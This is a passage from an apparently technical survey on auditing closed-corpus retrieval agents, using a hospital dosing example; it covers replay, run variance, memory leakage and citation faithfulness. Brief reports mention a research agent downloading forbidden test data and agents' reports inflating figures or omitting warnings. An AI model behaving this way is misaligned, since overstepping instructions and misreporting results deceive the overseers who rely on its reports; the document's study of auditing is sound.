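For everyday use, Yao and colleagues recommend adding the versions of the index and the database layout, the time, the program that sent the query, and which evidence it used or ignored. New papers enter the knowledge base as they arrive, but the system periodically freezes a release for evaluation and writing, so a snapshot can point to a fixed state. The recommended fields don't include the version of the language model, so the hospital would have to add it. Yao and colleagues' three analyses cover research projects and the files they produced, so it is still an open question whether an old snapshot can be replayed.

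A hash can show whether a text has changed, but the text can't be recovered from it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports a check of 7,230 stored passages in which every hash matched. It warns that this result doesn't establish that anyone can restore the evidence after an update or replay an earlier retrieval. If the hospital overwrites the June release in July and keeps only its hash, the officer can prove that the July text is different, but she can't search the June text.

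Privacy rules can also prevent a complete replay. BLAZE lets users delete their private material, which also removes the passages, extracted data and index entries. A later replay of any search that returned this material would be missing those results. *Actions with Receipts* recommends storing only the text that an audit needs and setting a time limit for personal data. Passage identifiers are enough for the hospital's trace, but the doctor's question and the agent's queries may still describe a patient, and a replay needs the queries.

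Even with a complete log of calls, it can be hard to check a claim. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, give the example of an agent whose paper claims an accuracy gain of 4.2 points when its experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. Both numbers are in the trace, but nothing connects them. Yin and colleagues propose giving each claim its own record, with a link to the evidence, the value taken from it and the result of any check. Entries are added to the log but never deleted, so a candidate that the agent rejected stays visible. In the hospital example, the claim "halve the dose" would link to a passage and to the sentence with the figure. Yin and colleagues give worked examples but don't measure whether the proposal helps reviewers.

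### A replay of 147 calls

The audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2 includes a replay test. An agent explored 26.5 million documents through a fixed set of tools, mostly by writing database queries, and the system logged every call. The researchers then used the same corpus to rerun all the deterministic, read-only calls from their three main runs, which made up 147 of the 227 tool calls.

Of the 147 calls, 144 (98.0%) returned the same rows as before, and 139 (94.6%) were identical byte for byte. The other five of the 144 returned the rows in a different order, which can change which rows the model sees if a program trims a long list before passing it to the model.

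In all three failures, the query sorted its results by some number and kept only the top few, and several items tied at the cutoff. The database could fill the last places with any of the tied items, and it returned different ones the second time. Two of the queries came from a ready-made tool that listed the most frequent websites, where some sites had equal document counts. The agent wrote the third query, in which six web addresses tied.

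The researchers changed that tool so that it always puts tied items in a fixed order, but they couldn't do the same for queries that the agent writes itself. A hospital can make searches repeatable more easily if its agent only sends words to a search tool. If the tool sorts passages by score and then by identifier, passages with equal scores always appear in the same order. If the agent can write its own database queries, the system should store the results as well as the queries.

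The test covers database queries over a fixed table. Retrievers that compare meanings may be less repeatable, since many use approximate search to save time, so the hospital should test its own. It can do this with little effort by replaying a day's queries overnight and looking for differences in the results.

### How much two runs differ

The same project shows that a good replay is little evidence that a fresh run will produce the same findings. In the three main runs, the agent looked for defects using the same model, instructions and corpus. It recorded two findings in one run, four in another and three in the third. It found the largest defect, a group of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, in all three runs and defined it identically each time. Each of the other six findings came from only one run, although some described the same underlying problem in different ways.

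Gupta, Bhatia and Li measured this variation in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), using a system that answers questions about Adobe-style product documentation. They took 739 questions, each with a page known to answer it, and ran each question ten times with the same model, tools, settings and documents. In a single run, the agent retrieved the right page 61.5% of the time. It found the page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For the 18.5% in between, about 137 questions, it found the page in some runs and missed it in others.

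A non-agentic version that searched once found the right page 61.8% of the time, almost the same as the agent's single-run rate. If its retriever is deterministic, that version fails on the same questions in every run, whereas the agent fails unpredictably. An operator who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

The answers varied too. A language model compared every pair of answers to the same question and judged 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs (about 24%) to be different in substance. Gupta and colleagues then looked for the first step at which the two runs differed, which was a search in 43.9% of the differing pairs. The most common single cause, at 20.1%, was a difference in the number of searches that the agent sent at once in its first round. For example, when asked about usage reports for one product, the agent sent four searches in one run and three in another, with different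 wording.

Sometimes the agent searched in one run but not in the other. For example, when asked whether a certain product was a data management platform, it searched the documentation in one run and answered immediately in another. In 18.0% of the differing pairs, the searches were the same or nearly the same, and only the final text differed. These include 185 pairs in which the answers contradicted each other on a fact. In one pair, the agent said in one run that a production sandbox can't be reset and in the other that it can, with caution. An officer who replayed both runs would get much the same passages, which wouldn't explain the contradiction.

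These percentages come from one system. An answer can be right even if the agent used a different page from the expected one, and the percentage assigned to each cause depends on the similarity thresholds that Gupta and colleagues chose. They also mention a tool for fetching web pages in their classification, so the collection may not have been entirely closed.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) used a much smaller closed collection, giving agents 200 HotpotQA questions, each with its own ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. Four models answered every question ten times. Even with so few paragraphs to search, they took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied least and Llama 3.1 70B most.

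Two other studies suggest that runs differ partly because of early choices and the search itself. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that call tools in several steps and traced 60% of the differences between runs to the first two steps. Vaguely worded tasks made the agents' tool inputs 28% less consistent. In *TaxoBench* (2026), models sorted research papers into a scheme of topics. When the models received a fixed set of papers, their scores on one measure had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 points over three runs. Scores varied more when the agents found the papers themselves.

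In five complete runs on BrowseComp-Plus, the ordinary agent in *QRAE* succeeded on an average of 13.7% of the questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A benchmark average can stay that steady even if the agent gets different questions right in each run.

Variation between runs can help identify answers that are likely to be wrong. In Mehta's tests, the models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths in ten runs, and 41% to 65% of the time on questions where they took four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard questions cause both more varied paths and more errors. Mehta also tried answering only when three runs agreed. Three of the four models then answered 54% to 62% of the questions, with 87% to 88% accuracy. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, barely improved.

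The hospital could run each dosing question three times and send disagreements to a pharmacist, at three times the cost. Agreement wouldn't prove an answer correct, since each model was consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions. A majority vote among the three runs added at most two points, because an agent that starts badly tends to do so in every run.

Gupta and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which they haven't tested, in which a program makes some of the early decisions, such as how many searches to send in the first round, and the model makes the rest. Turning off random sampling may not be enough to make a search repeatable, because the computers that run the model can also introduce differences.

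### Systems that remember earlier questions

So far, only the release, the index, the retriever and the model could differ between an old run and a new one. Many systems also store data from each question, such as a cache of results, a user profile or the agent's own notes. Under the containment premises, the model is not allowed to add text that later searches will return, but data stored outside the collection can still influence which documents the model finds.

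Suppose a doctor asks about the anticoagulant in June, and the agent misses the dialysis chapter. In July a colleague asks about dialysis, and the agent saves a note that the chapter exists. In August the officer reruns the June question against the June release. The agent reads its July note, opens the chapter and gives the right dose. The officer concludes that June's error happened by chance, although the agent had no such note in June.

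Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, call the resulting improvement "hindsight gain". They give a rule for preventing it. Let c(a) be the time at which document a entered the collection, t the time of the release, o(e) the time at which the system recorded memory entry e, and o(q) the time of the question. Every document and every memory entry that influences the rerun must satisfy

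c(a) ≤ t and o(e) < o(q)

Restoring the release takes care of the left-hand condition only.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect by arranging questions from three collections of tables and text in artificial sequences. The system stored the 50 best results for each question in a memory. For each new question, it looked up 32 similar questions and ranked the documents returned for those questions higher. One version could look up only earlier questions. The other was identical except that it could also look up later ones, as happens when somebody builds the memory from the full log.

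Making later questions available to the memory raised the share of relevant documents among the top 100 results in all 12 combinations of collection, sequence and retriever, by 2.62 to 5.24 percentage points. Without later questions, the memory lowered that share by 6.57 to 14.37 points compared with having no memory, so including them hid about a third to a half of the loss.

A second kind of memory recorded which documents had been useful, assuming, generously, that users always click on the right ones. This memory helped by 4.65 to 18.96 points, and access to later questions added another 4.11 to 9.58. On five sets of technical questions with real dates, this hindsight added 2.72 points. Both memories were simple, and the study measured retrieval rather than answer quality, so the figures may not carry over to an agent that writes notes, though the direction of the effects probably does.

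The hospital can avoid the problem by switching memory off. If the hospital keeps memory on, the system has to store the time of every entry and log which entries it used for each answer. To repeat the June question, the officer rebuilds the memory from entries made before the question was asked. Deleting the July notes from the current memory isn't enough, because the system may already have merged them into summaries. The rebuilt memory passes only if the agent used no later entries.

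Changes to the model raise a similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues point out that a service can't certify that its internal state is from an earlier date if it hides that state. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model in July, the officer can still read the June trace and replay its queries, but she can no longer run the June system.

### Reruns on the live web

Web queries are hard to replay. *DR Tulu* (2025), the paper on the research agent that Hu and colleagues later tested, describes sending 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the two requests were nearly simultaneous, and they differed more when the requests were a week apart.

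Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times on one day in April 2026. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of items in both, divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A typical report cited 79 different web addresses. The median overlap between the sources of two reports was just over 0.01, so two reports of that size would share about two addresses. The people, organisations, products and other things named in the reports overlapped more, with a median of 0.12. Pykälä and Kaski also counted how often the same thing appeared in both reports with the same page cited for it. The median pair had four such cases out of 678.

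They tested one question on one system, and the open-ended topic allowed many different choices. They also can't separate changes in the search results from changes in the agent's behaviour, because the service doesn't show enough of how it works. Nobody can rerun the same agent against the web as it was that day to check. With the June release, the officer can keep the collection fixed and attribute the differences to the system.

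Saved copies solve part of the problem. The hospital's own server stored the result lists and pages, a set called S, so the officer can read exactly what the agent received. A program can also take the place of the web in a rerun and return the stored results for any stored query. Such a rerun checks the rest of the system's record-keeping.

A fresh run is different because the agent will word its queries in new ways, and the server has no stored results for them. The officer could let the agent search S, but S holds only what the original run found. If that run missed the regulator's August warning, the new run will miss it too. She can therefore investigate one answer thoroughly but can't test whether the system would have done better on another attempt.

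### Whether people can use the trace

A trace with 30 searches and a hundred passages is little help if nobody can find the error in it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that carries out scientific research over many rounds. The system saves the question, the report and the code from each step in a structured record. A separate "audit agent" can search that record to answer a scientist's questions about it.

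In their first test, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on a project to classify stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor using the model GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to identify the false claims. It reached an F1 of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. Marking every claim as false would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without a trace must have missed most of the errors.

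The layout of the trace mattered too. The same auditor did less well on the traces of two other research agents, even though these usually contained the evidence. In one agent's trace, a summary pointed to a second file for the true figure, and only three of six audits noticed that the report had inflated it from 44.3% to 58.7%. The other agent's report left out a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence for the warning was scattered across several experiments, and all three audits missed it.

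In a smaller test with human reviewers, Queen and colleagues generated a paper from one of the system's runs and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people had an hour each to review it. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved record and an audit agent to question. Reviewers with the record and the agent found 3.50 of the inserted errors on average, and the others found 0.25. The group with the record and the agent reported 33 findings, 14 of which matched an inserted error. The other group reported 21, of which 1 matched.

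The size of the difference is uncertain because each group had four people. The design also can't separate the effect of the record from the effect of having an AI assistant to read it. The assistant made mistakes too. In one session it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper.

While building a model that predicts the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data it had been instructed to avoid. An audit agent traced the suspicious predictions to the download and identified the round when it happened. The team restored the state saved at the end of the fifth round, tightened the restrictions on file and web access, and resumed from there.

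Those records cover days of computing, but a dosing question takes minutes, so the hospital's officer has much less to read and may not need an audit agent. She would still benefit from a similarly organized record, with each search listed beside the passages it returned and each claim beside the passage it cites.

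## Whether the answer comes from the corpus or from the model's memory

Even when a complete trace includes the right page, the safety officer can't tell from it whether that page influenced the dose. Containment limits what the searches can return, but the model also writes from what it learned in training, whether it runs in an agent or a fixed pipeline. Drexler argued that even a narrow task can require that broad knowledge.

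### Correct, supported and dependent

People use the word "grounded" for several properties, and an answer can have some of them without the others. For example, the hospital's agent might tell the doctor to halve the dose for a dialysis patient and cite a page.

- The answer is correct if half the dose is what the patient should get. It can be correct even if the cited page is about storing the drug.
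- The page supports the answer if it tells staff to halve the dose. If the committee made a typing mistake there, the page and the answer are both wrong, and the page still supports the answer.
- The answer depended on the page if the agent would have answered differently had the page given a different rule. Suppose the agent remembered the rule from training, wrote it down, and then looked for a page that agreed. The answer is correct and the citation supports it, but the page played no part.

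*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls that last case post-rationalization, and considers a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. Post-rationalized citations can also be wrong, since a model that already knows the answer may cite a document just because the same word appears in it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They compared an instruction-tuned model with three search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and one did slightly worse. The study used only free computing, which limited the size of the models tested, so the rate may differ for large commercial models.

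A model may find the right document after it has settled on an answer, so correct citations don't show that the answer came from the corpus. Chen and colleagues report that on BrowseComp-Plus, with the neural retriever, an average of 91.8% of the documents o3 cited were ones annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 83.4% for GPT-5, 58.5% for GPT-4.1 and 20.0% for Qwen3-32B. This measure checks documents rather than individual claims, so it isn't comparable with the web figures of Onweller and colleagues.

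If the dose is right and the page confirms it, it makes no difference to that patient whether the agent answered from the release or from memory. But suppose the committee finds a mistake in the June release and corrects it in July. The correction reaches doctors only if the agent's answers depend on the release. If the agent answers from memory and then looks for a matching page, it may keep giving the old dose, and the officer who approved the new text will wrongly think she has fixed the problem.

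### Answering with and without documents

The simplest test is to ask the same questions under three conditions:

1. With no documents, which gives the score that the model reaches from memory.
2. With the passages that the system retrieves, which is how doctors would use it.
3. With the correct documents supplied by hand, which estimates the score that perfect retrieval would allow.

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (2024) reports all three for Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of questions called FRAMES:

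| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 40.8% |
| Two articles retrieved with BM25 | 45.2% |
| Four articles retrieved with BM25 | 47.4% |
| All the correct articles | 72.9% |

Retrieving four articles raises the score by 6.6 points over memory alone, about 14% of the total. The gain is small because BM25 found only about 15% of the correct articles. With all the correct articles, the model scores 72.9%, of which 32.1 points, or 44%, are a gain over memory alone. Someone who saw only the 72.9% might credit the documents with all of it.

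The test matters more for public collections than for private ones, because a model may have read a public collection in training. Tang and colleagues observe that researchers evaluate agentic systems almost exclusively on six sets of questions, including HotpotQA and Natural Questions, over public text older than the models. They conclude that part of every such score comes from the model's memory. The main results for BrowseComp-Plus include no run without documents, so they don't show how much of the 93.5% that GPT-4.1 scored with the correct documents it could have scored without them. The benchmark's questions are hard enough that this share is probably small.

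The difference between the scores with and without retrieval can also hide how many answers changed. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), retrieval corrected GPT-3's answers to 17% of the questions and made its answers to another 10% wrong, for a net gain of only seven points. The top retrieved document contained the right answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected and 14% of those it made wrong.

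To see how much of a score retrieval can claim, suppose the hospital asks 100 test questions and borrows those two rates. The other numbers here are invented:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without documents** | 35 | 10 |
| **Wrong without documents** | 17 | 38 |

The system answers 52 questions correctly with documents and 45 without. The model got 35 of the 52 right without documents too, so retrieval accounts for at most 17, and it may account for fewer. If the hospital repeats the run without documents and the model gets four of those 17 right, chance could explain those four gains, which leaves 13.

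The 35 questions are harder to judge because the model could have answered them from memory but may still have used the passages, as a pharmacist who knows a dose may look it up anyway. To find out, the hospital has to change the passages and see whether the answers change.

### Changing the evidence

Tang and colleagues describe CounterMem (Baklanov, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), a method for testing whether an answer comes from the corpus or from the model's memory. It removes the retrieved evidence or replaces it with contradictory evidence, keeps the rest of the system the same, and checks whether the answer changes. Tang and colleagues credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model cannot answer correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

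*FIDES* (2026) explains why researchers would edit a passage that the model is certain to see. On an ordinary test, a wrong answer may mean that the retriever found nothing useful or that the model ignored what it found. If researchers supply the passage themselves, only the second explanation is left.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, a different team from the one that measured hindsight gain, ran this kind of test on 15 systems. For each system they went through these steps:

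1. They asked each question without documents and kept the set K of questions that the system answered correctly.
2. They took a passage supporting the correct answer and edited one statement so that it supported a wrong answer of the same type, such as another video game in place of *Tomb Raider*.
3. They gave the system the edited passage under one of two instructions. The strict one made the documents the primary source of truth even if they looked mistaken. The soft one let the system's own knowledge override them.
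4. They counted the share of K for which the system now gave the planted answer.

On *Tomb Raider*, one model kept the right answer under the soft instruction and switched to the planted *Uncharted* under the strict one. The table gives the share of planted answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the edited statement in the passage:

| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
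|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Average of seven commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Zhou and colleagues count these switches as failures because the model gave up a correct answer. But if a model learned last year's dose and the June release contains a new one, the hospital wants the model to switch. Even under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 gave the passage's answer for only about one in five of the questions it already knew. Memory may not explain all the other replies. The edit changed only one statement, so other sentences may still have pointed to the original answer, and the count leaves out replies that gave both answers. A model also keeps its remembered answer more easily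 for a well-known video game than for a dose that changes every few years.

Search-R1, which writes its own queries, was among the systems that followed the passage most often, at 49.6% under the strict instruction. This doesn't show that search training makes a model depend on its sources, because the systems differ in other ways and each has its own set K. The result does suggest that following a passage and citing it faithfully are separate abilities, since the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested cited no more faithfully than the model they came from.

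The position of the edited statement also had an effect. Averaged over all 15 systems under the strict instruction, the planted answer won 37.0% of the time when the statement was near the end of the passage, 31.4% when it was near the beginning and 30.3% when it was in the middle. An exception for dialysis patients may therefore have less influence halfway down a long page than at the end.

A model's answer also depends on the other passages it is given. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) tested GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 on questions they already answered correctly. Both models abandoned their correct answers more readily as the share of misleading passages grew, and the effect was stronger for LLaMA-3.1. So if a test edits one page of the June release while five other pages repeat the original rule, the answer may not change even if the model is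 reading carefully.

### Running the test on an agent

*RAG-Stress* turned off live search, so even the search agents read only what the researchers gave them. In normal use, an edited page also changes what an agent searches for next. The hospital therefore has two versions of the test.

The hospital can save the exposed set E from a run, edit one passage in it, and have the model write the answer again without searching. This isolates the last step, and the officer can do it after an incident if the system kept the exact text and the hospital still has the same model. The hospital can also edit the page in a copy of the June release, rebuild the index, and run the whole agent again. This tests what a doctor would get, but the agent may not find the edited page, so the officer has to check the trace before she concludes that the answer came from the model's memory.

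Both versions need repeated runs, because an agent's answer can change from run to run. If the agent answers "halve the dose" in 19 of 20 runs with the original passage but in only three of 20 with the edited one, which gives the full dose, the answer depends on that passage. If the agent still answers "halve the dose" in 18 of 20 runs with the edited passage, the answer is coming from something else.

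Removing a passage is a weaker test than editing it. If the agent gives the same dose without the dialysis page, it may have remembered the dose or found it on another page. If two pages contain the same rule, each will look unnecessary when the officer removes them one at a time, even if the agent would fail with both removed.

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) measures the usefulness of each retrieved item by intervening on one at a time, but only for systems that search once. The computation grows quickly for an agent. If E holds 100 passages and the hospital tests each ten times, it has to generate the answer 1,000 times. GPT-5 cited about four documents per answer on BrowseComp-Plus, so testing only the cited ones would take about 40 generations, but it would miss uncited passages that shaped the answer.

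### When the corpus has no answer

Whether the system's answer depends on the release matters most when the release doesn't contain the answer. Suppose a doctor asks how to dose the anticoagulant in pregnancy and the June release doesn't cover it. The system should decline to answer. But the model may well give a dose from memory and cite pages about the drug that don't support it, because most retrievers return their best matches however poor they are.

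*EviScope* (2026) tests this with four versions of each question. One version includes the evidence, and another surrounds it with irrelevant passages. A third removes the evidence, and the system should decline to answer. The fourth adds a contradictory source, and the system should point out the contradiction. Because systems are scored on all four versions together, one that always answers or always declines can't score well. Both open models in the study did worse with a more elaborate prompt about how to act on the evidence than with a simpler one. A stronger commercial model missed fewer contradictions but still missed some.

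The evidence in *EviScope* is fixed for each version, so the test doesn't establish whether an agent that may search again declines more or less often than a fixed pipeline. An agent might decline more often because ten differently worded searches that find nothing about pregnancy are better grounds for declining than one. But it has also collected many more pages, and one of them may look close enough to cite. An agent can also skip the search altogether, as the one that Ferrazzi and colleagues tested did for about half of the factual claims it should have looked up.

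Training can push agents to guess when the collection doesn't contain the answer. Search-R1's training rewarded only correct answers, so replying "the collection doesn't cover this" earned no more than a wrong guess, while a correct guess earned the reward.

BrowseComp-Plus gives indirect evidence on whether agents can tell when they have failed. Its prompt instructs the model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and Chen and colleagues measured how far that confidence was from the model's accuracy. With the neural retriever, the calibration error was 9.1% for GPT-5, 16.8% for o3 and 54.7% for GPT-4.1. A rule such as "withhold any answer below 80% confidence" could work with GPT-5 but would be useless with GPT-4.1.

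More searching didn't reliably reduce error. When gpt-oss-20B went from its lowest effort setting to its highest, its searches rose from about two per question to 24, and its error fell from 36.3% to 27.8%. For gpt-oss-120B, searches rose from about two to 18, but error fell only from 41.0% to 40.3%. All the questions had an answer in the collection, so these figures don't directly measure declining to answer.

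The hospital can run the missing comparison itself. Staff can choose 200 questions that the June release answers, make a copy of the release without the passages that answer them, and put every question to the agent and to the fixed pipeline using both the original and the edited copy. They can then count how often each system answers without the evidence and how often it refuses when the evidence is available. This is possible because the collection is closed, so staff can search every document to confirm that they have removed a rule completely.

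### Remedies

Across the three main question sets in *RAG-Stress*, strictly instructing the model to use only its sources raised the share of planted answers by 10.9 to 13.5 points. Zhou and colleagues also compared the instruction's harm and benefit on 500 questions with two compressed 8-billion-parameter models. When the document was wrong, the models adopted its answer more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points. When the models had been wrong and the document was right, the instruction brought no clear improvement. These results may not hold for larger models, and the hospital would still have to test its own wording. An instruction to trust every document also gives more power to anyone who can slip false text into the collection, so the committee's control of each release becomes more important.

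A second model can check each claim against its cited passage, or a program can search the passage for the same figure. Either method can catch a dose that isn't in the passage, but not a remembered dose that happens to match it. A model used as the checker may also approve a claim because it matches the model's own memory, even if the passage doesn't support it. These checks cover only what the agent wrote, so an answer that gives the standard dose correctly but leaves out the dialysis exception can pass all of them.

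Even so, this remedy does the most for an individual patient. If the June release is sound, an answer whose every claim matches it is safe on those points, wherever the model got the answer. But the officer can't tell from the check whether the next correction to the release will change the next answer.

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a way to find conflicts between the retrieved passages and the model's memory. The system works out the answer that the passages imply, asks the model for its own answer, finds the statement on which the two conflict, and then decides between them. The researchers also insert mistakes into that written reasoning or cut it short. If the final answer doesn't change, the reasoning didn't produce it.

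To flag disagreements for a pharmacist, the hospital would only need to ask the model the same question once more without the documents. A disagreement might mean that the model's knowledge is out of date, that the model misread the page, or that the committee made an error, and all three are worth knowing. When the model's memory and the page agree, the comparison can't show which one the model used.

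The risk that a model answers from memory rather than from the corpus varies by question. Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, estimate how strongly a model has memorized something by asking the same question in different words and measuring how much the answers vary. The hospital could use this method to find the rules its model has memorized most strongly, and test those most thoroughly against edited pages.

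Researchers test models on invented documents so that memory can't supply the answers. *NeoQA*, for example, uses them to see whether models fall back on memory when the documents are insufficient. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that some of these tests compare scores on invented documents with scores on a different set of real ones, so a gap may only mean that one set was harder. Rewriting a real passage with false facts can also change its sentences and move the evidence. The fairest comparison keeps the question and the passage the same and changes only the fact.

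Each new release gives the hospital such a pair. Suppose 30 rules changed between May and June. Staff ask one question about each rule with the May release loaded and again with the June release, much as Lewis and colleagues did with their two copies of Wikipedia. If the answers follow the loaded release for 24 of the 30 questions, the system passes on 80%. For the other six, the trace shows whether the agent never reached the page or had it in E and gave another rule anyway. Only the second kind of failure suggests that the answer came from memory.

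This test leaves out the rules that didn't change, which are most of them, so the hospital needs edited copies to test those. It also has to repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model, because a model trained after June may have learned the new national guideline and could give June's dose correctly without reading the June release.

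## What a closed corpus leaves out and what it keeps out

Because the hospital limits its agent to the June release, the agent can't search any document outside it. But only the hospital's own committee can supply text to the agent, and the agent's queries don't reach any outside company. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what doctors ask and on which other files the agent can read.

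### The same model with a corpus and with the web

In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave one model, GPT-5 mini, either a closed collection or live web search. They sampled 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: BrowseComp-Plus, which a different team built; HotpotQA, whose answers are in Wikipedia; and LOONG, whose questions are about the annual reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. Half of the sampled LOONG questions require a single figure, and most of the rest require comparing a figure across several companies.

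For the closed collection, they gathered the documents that go with the sampled questions, cut them into passages and spread the passages over ten servers. The model split a complicated question into simpler searches before seeing any results. A program then sent each search to the best-matching servers and passed the top passages to the model. This is a fixed pipeline, since no search could build on the results of an earlier one.

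For the web, the model used OpenAI's search tool in two settings. In the search-only setting, it had to search every time and use only what it found. In the default setting, it could search, answer from memory, or ask the user to clarify. The table gives correctness scores out of 100. For the last column, the model answered from memory without any documents.

| Questions | Closed collection | Web, search-only | Web, default | Memory alone |
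|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG, single figure | 79 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 0 |
| LOONG, comparison | 63 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | 86 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 79 | 37.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

The two web settings differ by at most four points, so letting the model skip the search made little difference. On HotpotQA, searching the web worked as well as searching the collection, and the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly without searching either one.

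On the single-figure questions, the web agent reliably found the right company and then reported the wrong number. The web often has several numbers for one item, such as the original filing, a later correction, an adjusted figure and a finance website's own calculation. One company's filing showed a loss of \$0.12 per share, while the figure from the web was \$30.92, a gap that can arise when a company merges its shares. Many of these other figures are defensible, so part of the 60-point difference exists because the benchmark treats the filing as the right answer. The hospital wants a similar rule because an older guideline, a foreign leaflet and the June release may each give a defensible dose, and the doctor should get the one the hospital adopted.

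On BrowseComp-Plus, the search-only agent failed on 63 questions. In 33 cases it reported finding nothing that fit all the clues. In the other 30 it named the wrong person or thing and cited a page for it.

The comparison favours the closed collection, which held only the documents that go with the sampled questions. Chen, Bilal and colleagues even left out the misleading pages that come with BrowseComp-Plus. The comparison also changes both of the designer's choices at once. Write A for accuracy, f or a for a fixed pipeline or an agent, and c or w for corpus or web. Then

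A(f,c) − A(a,w) = [A(f,c) − A(a,c)] + [A(a,c) − A(a,w)]

The left-hand side is 41 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but the experiment has no figure for A(a,c), an agent searching the same collection. The pipeline already scored nearly as high as the model did when given all the right documents, so an agent probably couldn't have done much better. Most of the 41 points would then come from the collection. Hu and colleagues measured the second bracket directly. DR Tulu scored about 34 points higher on their closed collection than on the web, but that collection also contained every right paper.

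Neither team ran all four combinations with the same model. The hospital could do so with a few hundred questions its doctors have asked, including some that the June release doesn't answer. Web search should do better on those.

### Missing and outdated documents

A committee has to choose its documents before it knows the questions. Yin, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a collection chosen this way in *ScholarStack*. Their system, built at Alibaba, turns research papers into structured notes for agents. Each basic note keeps a statement with its conditions and source sentence, and other notes group papers or summarise several of them. From a library of 64,183 papers, a program picked 900 without looking at the test questions. It chose 720 to represent different topics and 180 because other papers in the library often cite them.

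For 31 of the 50 test questions, none of the right papers was among the 900. The agent could still find them because it could search the whole library, but an agent confined to the 900 could not have found them, however well it searched.

The notes helped a little on the 19 questions that the 900 papers covered. The agent with the notes scored 76.3% for ranking a right paper first, compared with 71.1% for an agent that had the same papers as plain text. On the other 31 questions, both agents scored 61.3%. This suggests that a prepared collection helps only where it covers the question. But with a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the notes helped on the uncovered questions too (71.0% against 64.5%). Groups of 19 and 31 questions are also too small to support a firm conclusion.

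An agent also has to be careful about how it reports a search that finds nothing. *ScholarStack* treats a lack of evidence as a sign of limited coverage, not as proof that no relevant work exists. The hospital's agent can tell a doctor that the June release has no rule for pregnancy, and staff can confirm that, but the agent can't conclude that the dose stays the same in pregnancy.

An outdated document is harder to notice than a missing one. If the regulator lowered the dose in August, an agent searching the June release finds the old dose. Its answer is wrong but passes every audit check, because the page is in C_v, the page supports the claim, and the answer depends on the page.

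The operator can at least estimate the delay. Suppose the committee publishes a release every T months and needs r months to review a change. A change that arrives at a random time then waits

r + T/2

months on average before doctors see it. With monthly releases and a month of review, that is six weeks.

### The work of choosing documents

The hospital could try to avoid gaps by loading every guideline it can find, but extra documents make the right ones harder to find. Chen, Bilal and colleagues also tried putting their whole collection into a single index, without routing each search to particular servers, and accuracy on LOONG fell to between a quarter and a third of what it had been. Annual reports use the same headings and line items, and for a sizeable share of questions the first useful passage ranked between 100th and 1,000th. An index full of near-identical dosing tables from different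 countries would have the same problem. The committee can reduce it by keeping such tables in separate branches and putting the name of the guideline on every passage.

Preparing documents takes work even after somebody has chosen them. Students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus, and models can take over only part of such work. In one *ScholarStack* test, the system used about 25 million tokens to prepare notes for 500 papers, or 50,000 per paper. By the second project on a topic, it had saved at least that many tokens compared with an agent that carried its whole conversation from task to task.

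Agents that kept their own notes used far fewer tokens than the other agents the system was compared with. The system saved only 51,000 to 90,000 uncached tokens per project over them, so it would take hundreds of projects to recover the tokens spent on preparation. Its literature reviews were better, though. In the first round of projects, they cited 72% of the relevant papers, compared with 39% for the note-keeping agents.

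Notes also lose detail. On questions about a single paper, an agent using the notes scored 0.571, while one using the full text scored 0.615 but read about three times as much. The hospital should therefore let its agent open the original page behind any note.

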